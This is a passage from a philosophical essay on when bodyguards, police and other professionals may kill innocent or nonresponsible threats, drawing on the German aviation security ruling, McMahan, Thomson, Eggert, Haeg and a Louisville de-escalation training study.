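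The court's reasoning is harder to apply to a mentally ill or drugged pilot. The court says the state may defend people against someone who unlawfully attacks them, which seems to cover him. But its explanation of why shooting hijackers respects their dignity assumes that they control what they do. The lawmakers expected some of these incidents to involve mentally unstable people, but the court did not consider such pilots separately. The man over Frankfurt, whom the court describes as confused, had threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. He got his call, landed and didn't resist arrest, so he could evidently still respond to other people. A pilot whom a villain has drugged as heavily as Thomson's driver might be unable to do that.

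If we follow the explanation strictly, the state must let the drugged pilot fly into a tower full of people. Many would find that impossible to accept, and some might reject the judgment altogether because of it. A lesser-evil justification would permit killing one innocent pilot to save hundreds, and perhaps also shooting down the passengers. The German court denied that a peacetime law may allow the state to kill innocent people to save others. The state has a duty to protect the people in the tower, but only by lawful means.

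On this view, a public official may have fewer permissions than a private person. A hiker who could stop the plane might justify doing so as the lesser evil, but a minister acting under a law could not. The court held only that parliament may not declare such a killing lawful in advance. It didn't decide how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway, which leaves room for an excuse. An officer who wanted a law permitting the shot at Threat would face the same objection, and couldn't cite the lives in the tower in reply.

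### A rule for uncertain cases

Officers usually know much less than they would in the well case. Someone with a knife may be a murderer, or a man in a psychotic episode who thinks he is fighting off demons, and the victim may die before officers find out which. Perhaps a general rule can permit officers to shoot, even though it will lead them to kill some innocent people.

Suppose there are 100 attacks, each by one attacker on one victim, and 90 of the victims will die unless the police shoot. Twenty of the attackers are nonresponsible, and officers can't tell which. If officers always shoot, they kill 20 innocent attackers and save 90 victims. Even someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die might accept a rule of always shooting, since it saves more than four victims for every innocent attacker killed.

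An officer who knows only these averages has a 90% chance of saving the victim by shooting and a 20% chance of killing someone innocent. The earlier calculation counted killing an innocent person as four times as hard to justify as failing to save one, so the reason against shooting is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, and the reason in favour is 0.9. The officer may therefore shoot, but only just. If killing were counted as five times as hard to justify, the reason against would rise to 1.0 and shooting would be wrong. This ignores any objection to killing the responsible attackers, some of whom would not have killed anybody. Miller describes an Australian case in which a detective shot a man who had allegedly aimed a revolver at him that turned out to be an imitation.

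Now suppose the officer knows that this attacker is not responsible. The chance of killing someone innocent rises from 20% to 100%, so the reason against shooting rises from 0.8 to 4. The reason in favour is still at most 1, because shooting will save at most one victim, so the averages no longer help to justify it.

This is not visible in the totals because they combine two kinds of attack. If the nonresponsible attackers are as dangerous as the others, 18 of their 20 attacks would be fatal.

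| Attackers | Number shot | Victims saved |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 80 | 72 |
| Nonresponsible | 20 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 90 |

Most of the rule's benefit comes from shooting responsible attackers. Shooting the innocent ones kills 20 people to save 18, and would save only 20 even if all their attacks were fatal. An officer who knows that the driver has been drugged can't justify shooting him by citing the 72 victims saved from responsible attackers, because their survival doesn't depend on shooting him.

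A supporter of the rule could appeal to its indirect effects. If officers had to hold fire whenever they knew an attacker was not responsible, they might hesitate in other cases, and murderers might pretend to be mad. If the exception spared two innocent attackers but the hesitation led to the deaths of five victims, legislators would have a good reason to leave the exception out of the law, and perhaps to tell prosecutors not to charge an officer who shot someone he knew to be innocent. But as Wasserman said about lawyers and confidentiality, a person who knows that his own case is an exception still has to decide what to do, and the officer's choice about the driver will rarely affect what other officers do later.

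The rule may be good for people on average but bad for someone who is more likely to be a nonresponsible attacker than a victim. A woman who has psychotic episodes in which she becomes violent, for example, may be much more likely to be one of the 20 than one of the 90. The Federal Constitutional Court thought that attackers should bear the risk of mistakes about their intentions, since they started the danger and can end it by turning away. This woman did not choose to start the danger and may be unable to end it, so she can complain about the rule. Her complaint doesn't show that the rule is wrong, because the victims can't avoid the danger either, but it gives the state a strong reason to pay for better ways of recognising and stopping people like her.

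The rule exists because attackers are hard to tell apart, but no officer could mistake a man falling down a well for a murderer, so he was never among the 100.

### Guarding a head of government

Some bodyguards work for the state, such as the Secret Service agents who protect the US president. Like other officials, they act for the public, but their job is to keep one particular person alive. They might seem to have the best claim to shoot Threat, because they combine Guard's loyalty with an officer's authority.

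It is fair to give a prime minister more protection than other people get, since a prime minister has more enemies. Police guard witnesses for the same reason. The assignment determines who must stay close, watch the crowd and perhaps take a bullet, but it doesn't cancel the bodyguard's duties to everyone else. Similarly, a nurse assigned to one patient may not save him by taking blood from another patient against that patient's will.

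Miller gives an example of how narrow a bodyguard's powers can be. Hussein Said tried to assassinate the Israeli ambassador in England and ran off when his gun jammed. A bodyguard chased him, fired a warning shot, told him to surrender, and then shot and wounded him. According to Miller, the judge held that the shooting was illegal because Said was no longer an immediate threat to anyone. If guarding an ambassador didn't entitle the bodyguard to shoot a fleeing attacker, it is hard to see how guarding a president could entitle anyone to kill an innocent man.

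Loyalty to the person can even conflict with the duties of the office. In the last of Brennan's cases, Ann, a janitor, is cleaning the White House Situation Room when the president decides to launch every American nuclear weapon at Russia. She tries to restrain him and fails, so she takes a gun from a Secret Service agent and shoots the president. If she acts rightly, the agent shouldn't shoot her to save the president. The agent protects the president on behalf of the public, and it would not serve the public for him to survive and launch the weapons.

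So the best argument for the state bodyguard is based on what the public would lose. McMahan allows that killing Threat might be justified as the lesser evil if his victim's death would start a war. Suppose a prime minister is at the bottom of the well, and killing Threat is still four times as hard to justify as failing to save someone. The prime minister's own life counts for one, so saving the prime minister must also prevent more than three other expected deaths. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the death would start a war that kills 10,000 people, saving the prime minister prevents ten other expected deaths, and the bodyguard may shoot. If the chance is one in 10,000, it prevents only one, and the bodyguard may not.

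Nobody at the rim can tell these chances apart while a man is falling. In most democracies the second figure is probably still far too high. Governments have deputies and rules of succession so that the state can survive a leader's death, and Lyndon Johnson took the oath of office within about two hours of John F. Kennedy's. An assassination by a foreign agent might start a war, but a death caused by a gust of wind is less likely to. People could also die in less dramatic ways after the loss of a good prime minister, for instance if a peace agreement or a vaccination programme collapsed. But a bodyguard is badly placed to predict that, and the prime minister, whose own life is at stake, can't be relied on to judge it impartially.

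The argument can also count against protecting a leader. If the prime minister is about to start a pointless war, the public would be better off with the deputy, and the bodyguard would have less reason to shoot Threat than a hiker trying to save an ordinary walker. Secret Service agents protecting former presidents could appeal to the argument only in very unusual cases, because a former president's death would seldom put anyone else in danger.

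The German judges would probably reject the argument even for a serving chancellor. They left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives when an attack aims to destroy the state, but said that the hijackings covered by the law, even politically motivated ones, were not attacks of that kind. A man falling on the chancellor is not attacking the state. Those who accept lesser-evil justifications will find this too strict in some cases. Suppose that for the next hour only the prime minister can cancel a missile launch. Then the bodyguard may shoot Threat to save the people in the target city, and a hiker or a private guard may do so for the same reason. The bodyguard probably has to shoot, since the post exists partly to prevent such disasters. Threat would still have had a right to life, so his family would have a claim to compensation, which the public should pay.

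## How much danger must a professional accept before killing?

In most versions of the well case so far, Guard can only shoot Threat or let Client die. Defenders can often put themselves in danger instead. Guard might grab Threat's coat at the edge and risk going over with him. In the meadow, he might run out and push Client clear of the truck. Whether he may kill depends partly on whether he must take such a risk first.

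### Ranking the ways to defend someone

The most basic version of the necessity requirement, that a defender must use whatever means does the least harm, is too simple. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man on a ledge can stop a would-be murderer by pushing him off, which will break the murderer's leg, or escape by jumping, which will break his own arm. Jumping does less harm, but most people think he may push. A common explanation is that harm counts for less when it falls on someone liable to it.

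If Thomson is right that the drugged driver is liable to be killed, this discount extends to innocent threats, and Guard may count the driver's life for less than his own, though perhaps not for as little as a murderer's. On McMahan's view and on the prerogative view, the driver keeps his right to life, so his death counts in full.

Defenders also have to consider how likely each option is to work. On the traditional rule, a defender may reject a less harmful option if it is even slightly less likely to succeed. McMahan disagrees in *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016). In one of his examples, a woman can kill her two culpable attackers, which gives her a 99% chance of survival, or save herself for certain in a way that also kills a bystander. McMahan holds that she must choose the first option.

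McMahan suggests taking the least harmful option as the baseline and asking whether a more harmful option would do enough extra good to be proportionate. Suppose a woman can stop a murderer without harming him, but would get a painful bruise. Killing him would only save her from the bruise, so it is unnecessary. If the milder option would leave her with two broken legs, killing him might be justified. She could still choose to spare him and have her legs broken, but McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her could not make that choice for her.

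A bodyguard may therefore have less freedom than his client to spare an attacker when she would bear the harm. But McMahan's attacker is a murderer, so this may not hold when the threat is innocent. Eggert (2024), in *Necessity and Other-Defence*, thinks that a pedestrian should accept a small injury rather than kill a careful driver who has lost control of his car, because the driver bears so little responsibility. The drugged driver bears none, so if Guard can save Client by pushing her hard enough to sprain her wrist, he shouldn't shoot the driver to prevent the sprain.

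Lawyers also disagree about necessity. *Unnecessary Self-defence* (2026), an article in the Oxford Journal of Legal Studies, argues that the law states the requirement inconsistently, that the differences substantially affect who has a defence, and that the requirement should be abandoned.

### The truck at 10% and at 60%

Suppose Guard can push Client through a gate too narrow for the truck. Client and the driver would both be unharmed, but Guard would have a 10% chance of being killed. A hiker standing beside Guard has the same kind of gun and would run the same risk by pushing Client through the gate.

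Most people think a stranger may refuse to run a 10% risk of death to save someone. It doesn't follow that the hiker may shoot the driver instead of taking that risk. He may not if McMahan is right, but he may if Thomson is right, because the driver is then liable and can't demand that a stranger risk death to spare him.

Guard can't refuse the risk so easily, because he agreed to run some risks for Client. If he had no gun, he would have to push her through the gate. It would be odd if carrying a gun allowed him to kill someone to avoid a danger he would have to face without one. So although a contract can't take away the driver's rights, it can leave Guard with one less reason to infringe them.

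Guard might object that he made his promise to Client, who doesn't care how he saves her, so he only has to risk his life when there is no safer way. A firefighter, likewise, has to enter a burning house to save someone only if she can't put the fire out from the street. But her safer option hurts nobody, whereas shooting the driver is safer only for Guard. The driver can point out, without claiming a benefit under the contract, that Guard can't call the push too much to ask when he has already agreed to do it.

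At a 60% risk, the job probably doesn't require Guard to push. Few contracts could reasonably cover a risk that high, and on Cordelli's view nobody can sign away the decision whether to face almost certain death. If the job doesn't require pushing, what Guard may do depends on the driver's moral position.

| View of the driver | 10% risk to Guard | 60% risk to Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Liable (Thomson) | Guard must push Client clear, though the hiker may shoot | Guard may shoot |
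| Not liable, but Client may kill him and can pass that permission on | Guard must push Client clear | Disputed |
| Not liable, and nobody may kill him (McMahan) | Guard must push Client clear | Guard may push her clear or let her die |

The disputed case is the hardest. Suppose, as before, that killing an innocent person is four times as hard to justify as failing to save one, and that Client may count her own life five times and has authorised Guard to do the same. Without the gate, he could shoot. With it, he can push her clear instead, so shooting would only spare him the 60% risk. Even if he also counts his own life five times, avoiding that risk counts for 0.6 × 5, or 3, which is less than the 4 for killing an innocent person. By McMahan's method, he may not shoot. But he doesn't have to push her clear either, so he may apparently let her die. Client is then worse off with the gate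 than without it, although the gate only added a way to save her.

One solution is to count an option as reasonably available only if morality requires the defender to take it. The gate then no longer counts as an available option, and Guard may shoot. Someone who cares more about the driver can reply that Guard may decline the risk but may not make the driver bear the consequences. The reply seems stronger when the risk is 30% than when it is 90%, and it is hard to say where it stops being convincing.

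Even a 10% risk of death is high. American loggers, who have one of the country's most dangerous jobs, die at work at a rate of about one in 1,000 a year, so Guard would face about as much risk in a few seconds as a logger faces in a century. But a guard who takes the job accepts only a small chance of ever having to face that risk. If one guard in 200 has to face it each year, a guard's yearly risk of dying this way is one in 2,000. People take jobs with that level of risk, and a guard who wanted to exclude it should have told his client.

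### What protection officers do

Protective agencies such as the US Secret Service train agents to cover the person they are protecting and get them away. When John Hinckley fired six shots at Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel in 1981, an agent, Jerry Parr, pushed the president into his car. Another, Tim McCarthy, turned towards the gunfire and was shot. Other people wrestled Hinckley to the ground, and no agent shot him. A jury later found him not guilty by reason of insanity.

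An agent can usually move a president faster than he can find a gunman in a crowd, and firing back may hit somebody else. The agents who didn't shoot Hinckley weren't acting on a belief that he was insane. Covering and evacuating someone also has a moral advantage over shooting, since an agent can do it without knowing whether the attacker is responsible for what he is doing.

Shielding doesn't always work. One of Hinckley's bullets bounced off the car and hit Reagan, who nearly died. If shooting the driver were certain to save Client and pushing her clear had a 70% chance, pushing would put the extra danger on her rather than on Guard. With Client's life counted five times, shooting would add 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, which is still less than 4. A client could fairly ask whether she would have hired Guard had she known he would accept those odds. If the driver were a murderer, Guard could simply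 shoot.

Training also gives people a reason to expect a guard to shield his client. A firm that advertises officers with this training but sends one who has only learned to shoot has misled the client and made it more likely that someone like the driver will die.

### Soldiers and civilians

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about soldiers. Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005) that a state fighting terrorists owes its own soldiers more protection than it owes uninvolved foreigners in places it doesn't control. They stressed that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in the New York Review of Books in 2009 that soldiers must accept extra risk to spare civilians, whichever side they belong to. They imagined militants hiding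 among different groups, some Israeli and some not, and argued that soldiers should take the same care in every case.

If, as McMahan thinks, an innocent threat has the same protection as a bystander, then Margalit and Walzer's argument about civilians implies that Guard should run risks to spare the driver. Without that premise, the argument doesn't carry over, because the civilians threaten nobody and the driver will kill Client. Thomson could agree with Margalit and Walzer about civilians and still hold that the hiker may shoot.

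Kasher and Yadlin's argument doesn't help Guard either, because he isn't a conscript and can resign. Their ranking also puts a state's own civilians, and people under its control, ahead of its soldiers. A police officer who meets the drugged driver in the officer's own country is dealing with someone under the state's control, who is probably also a citizen, so the ranking gives the officer's safety no priority.

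If Guard dies pushing Client clear of the first attack, nobody may be left to protect her from another. This may justify him in refusing some risks, for her sake rather than his own. Many soldiers could make the same argument, since their deaths can endanger the rest of their unit. Guard's argument has little force in the meadow, where the truck can't follow Client through the gate.

### When someone else could do it

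Suppose Guard can save Client only by shooting, but a second guard standing closer to her can push her through the gate. Eggert asks whether one defender's milder option can make another defender's force unnecessary. On what she calls the agent-centred view, it can't, because each person only has to choose the least harmful of their own options. She defends the target-centred view, on which the person facing the force should suffer no more than the least harm needed to stop him, whoever inflicts it.

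In her main example, a pedestrian could blow up the careful driver's car with a grenade, but a rescuer will press a button that raises spikes in the road and only injures the driver. Eggert thinks the pedestrian may not use the grenade. The only reason for defensive force is to prevent harm, since it is not a punishment. What each defender can do also depends largely on luck, such as who has which weapon, and she sees no good reason to let that luck determine how much the driver suffers.

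One objection is that victims who defend themselves gain something, such as honour, that they wouldn't gain by relying on a rescuer. Eggert doubts this, and says that even if it is true, it affects how much harm is proportionate rather than which means are necessary. A bodyguard can't make the objection on his own behalf, since he is defending someone else.

The requirement is weaker when people don't know what others will do. A victim who can't tell whether a slow rescuer will arrive in time needn't risk her life by waiting. But Eggert thinks a man on a trolley track who faces two broken legs may have to wait if turning the trolley would break a bystander's foot, because his legs would heal and he could receive compensation. She adds that people may have a duty to reduce the uncertainty by trying to get others to act.

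This duty is more demanding for professionals than for strangers. Bodyguards work in teams, carry radios and can decide beforehand who will move the client. Guard can shout to his colleague by name, while the hiker may not know that the man by the gate is a guard. If the colleague freezes and Guard can see that nobody will push Client clear, Guard's shot may be necessary after all. The colleague would then be partly to blame for the driver's death, although he did not fire.

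Eggert applies the requirement only to different ways of achieving the same end. Suppose two villains are about to kill two people. A rescuer can save one person by killing a villain or the other by breaking a villain's finger, but she can't save both. Eggert thinks the rescuer may toss a coin, since both victims deserve a chance. Kieran Oberman thinks she must break the finger, because she can save a life without killing anyone.

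Oberman's answer is much more attractive when the people posing the threats are innocent. Suppose Guard has two clients in the meadow and two drugged drivers are heading for them. He can't save both clients. Saving one would require killing a driver, but he could save the other by pushing her through the gate. Eggert defends tossing a coin on the ground that giving each victim a chance matters more than reducing harm to people who are liable, but these drivers aren't liable unless Thomson is right. If Guard tosses a coin, he has an even chance of having to kill a driver when he could have saved one client without killing anyone.

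### Choices made before the attack

Defenders sometimes lack a milder option because of something they did earlier. Suppose a man with a Taser and a gun throws away the Taser just before a villain attacks him, so he can defend himself only by shooting. *Necessity Historically Considered* (Schwartz 2020) argues that a killing can be excessive even if it is the least harmful response left when the attack comes, because the defender must choose the least harmful means as soon as he has solid grounds for presuming that an attack will happen. If he doesn't acquire or keep that means, he may be unable to undo his breach of this requirement.

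Schwartz distinguishes excessive harm, which achieves something valuable, from wanton harm, which achieves nothing. He thinks shooting the villain can be the lesser evil, so he doesn't conclude that the man must let the villain kill him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonas Haeg objects in *Necessity Over Time* (2025) that third parties have no more reason to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. Haeg also thinks the man may kill several villainous attackers, even though that would not be the lesser evil.

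Haeg proposes that only the options a defender has at the time matter when the attacker is culpable, but that the defender's earlier choices also matter when the person he faces isn't culpable. If he gave up a milder option, killing that person is harder to justify, although it may still be permissible. For example, a man in a psychotic episode can complain that the defender left a Taser at home, while a murderer can't.

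Professionals choose much of their training and equipment in advance, so on Haeg's view, innocent threats have more grounds for complaint against them than against passers-by. For example, if Guard could have stopped the truck with road spikes he left at the office, his shot is harder to justify than the hiker's.

But if Guard may no longer shoot because he carelessly left the spikes behind, Client will die because of his mistake. It may be better to apply Haeg's view by requiring Guard to accept more danger. A guard who brought the spikes and found that they didn't work might have to accept a 10% risk to push Client clear before he may shoot, and a guard who left them behind might have to accept a 30% risk. The extra danger then falls on the person who made the mistake rather than on Client or the driver.

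The case is different if Client made the choice, for example by telling Guard to leave the spikes behind because they spoiled the look of her car, or by buying a cheaper service that didn't include them. On the prerogative view, her own permission to kill the driver would then be weaker, and Guard can't get a stronger permission from her than she has.

There must be a limit to how much defenders have to prepare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender's earlier choices count for less the more burdensome it is to keep milder options available. A bodyguard doesn't have to carry a net everywhere in case the wind blows someone down a well. Schwartz's condition is also hard to apply to a single guard, who seldom has good reason to presume that any particular attack will happen. But the commanders of a large police department can be nearly certain that their officers will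 meet psychotic people with knives this year, even if they can't say where or when. If preparation matters, those commanders have the strongest duty to prepare.

Officers can also make an attack more likely. Haeg argued in 2024 that someone who could reasonably foresee that his insults would undermine another person's self-control acquires a duty to protect that person, which weakens his right to use force in defence. The argument seems to apply to an officer who could foresee that cornering a confused man would make him lunge, although the officer, unlike someone who insults a rival, may have a good reason to approach him.

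### Whether training reduces force

The Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, developed the ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment and Tactics) course mainly for encounters with people in crisis who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. Officers learn to keep their distance, take cover, slow the encounter down and talk, so that they have more choices before anyone gets hurt.

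Robin Engel and colleagues (2022) evaluated the course in Louisville, Kentucky, in *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior*. The city's police trained their patrol divisions in stages, in random order, so the researchers could compare trained divisions with those still waiting. This makes it less likely that a citywide change, such as a fall in crime, explains the results. After training, uses of force fell by about 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%.

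In Louisville, officers' injuries fell along with their use of force. If that is typical, officers who keep their distance and talk are not usually giving up their own safety to spare an attacker, although police officers often describe restraint as that kind of sacrifice. They would then differ from the guard at the gate, who can spare the driver only by putting himself in danger. It would also be hard for a department to justify skipping the training as a way to protect its staff.

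The study relies on officers' reports of their own uses of force, and training may change what they write down as well as what they do, although an injury is harder to leave out. Most uses of force are also far less serious than a shooting, and one city has too few fatal shootings in a year to show whether the course prevents them. The study also does not show how often an officer who did everything right would still have had to choose between killing an innocent attacker and letting someone die. That choice probably arises less often than officers expect, but it can arise when there is no time to talk, such as when the attacker is driving a truck at full speed.
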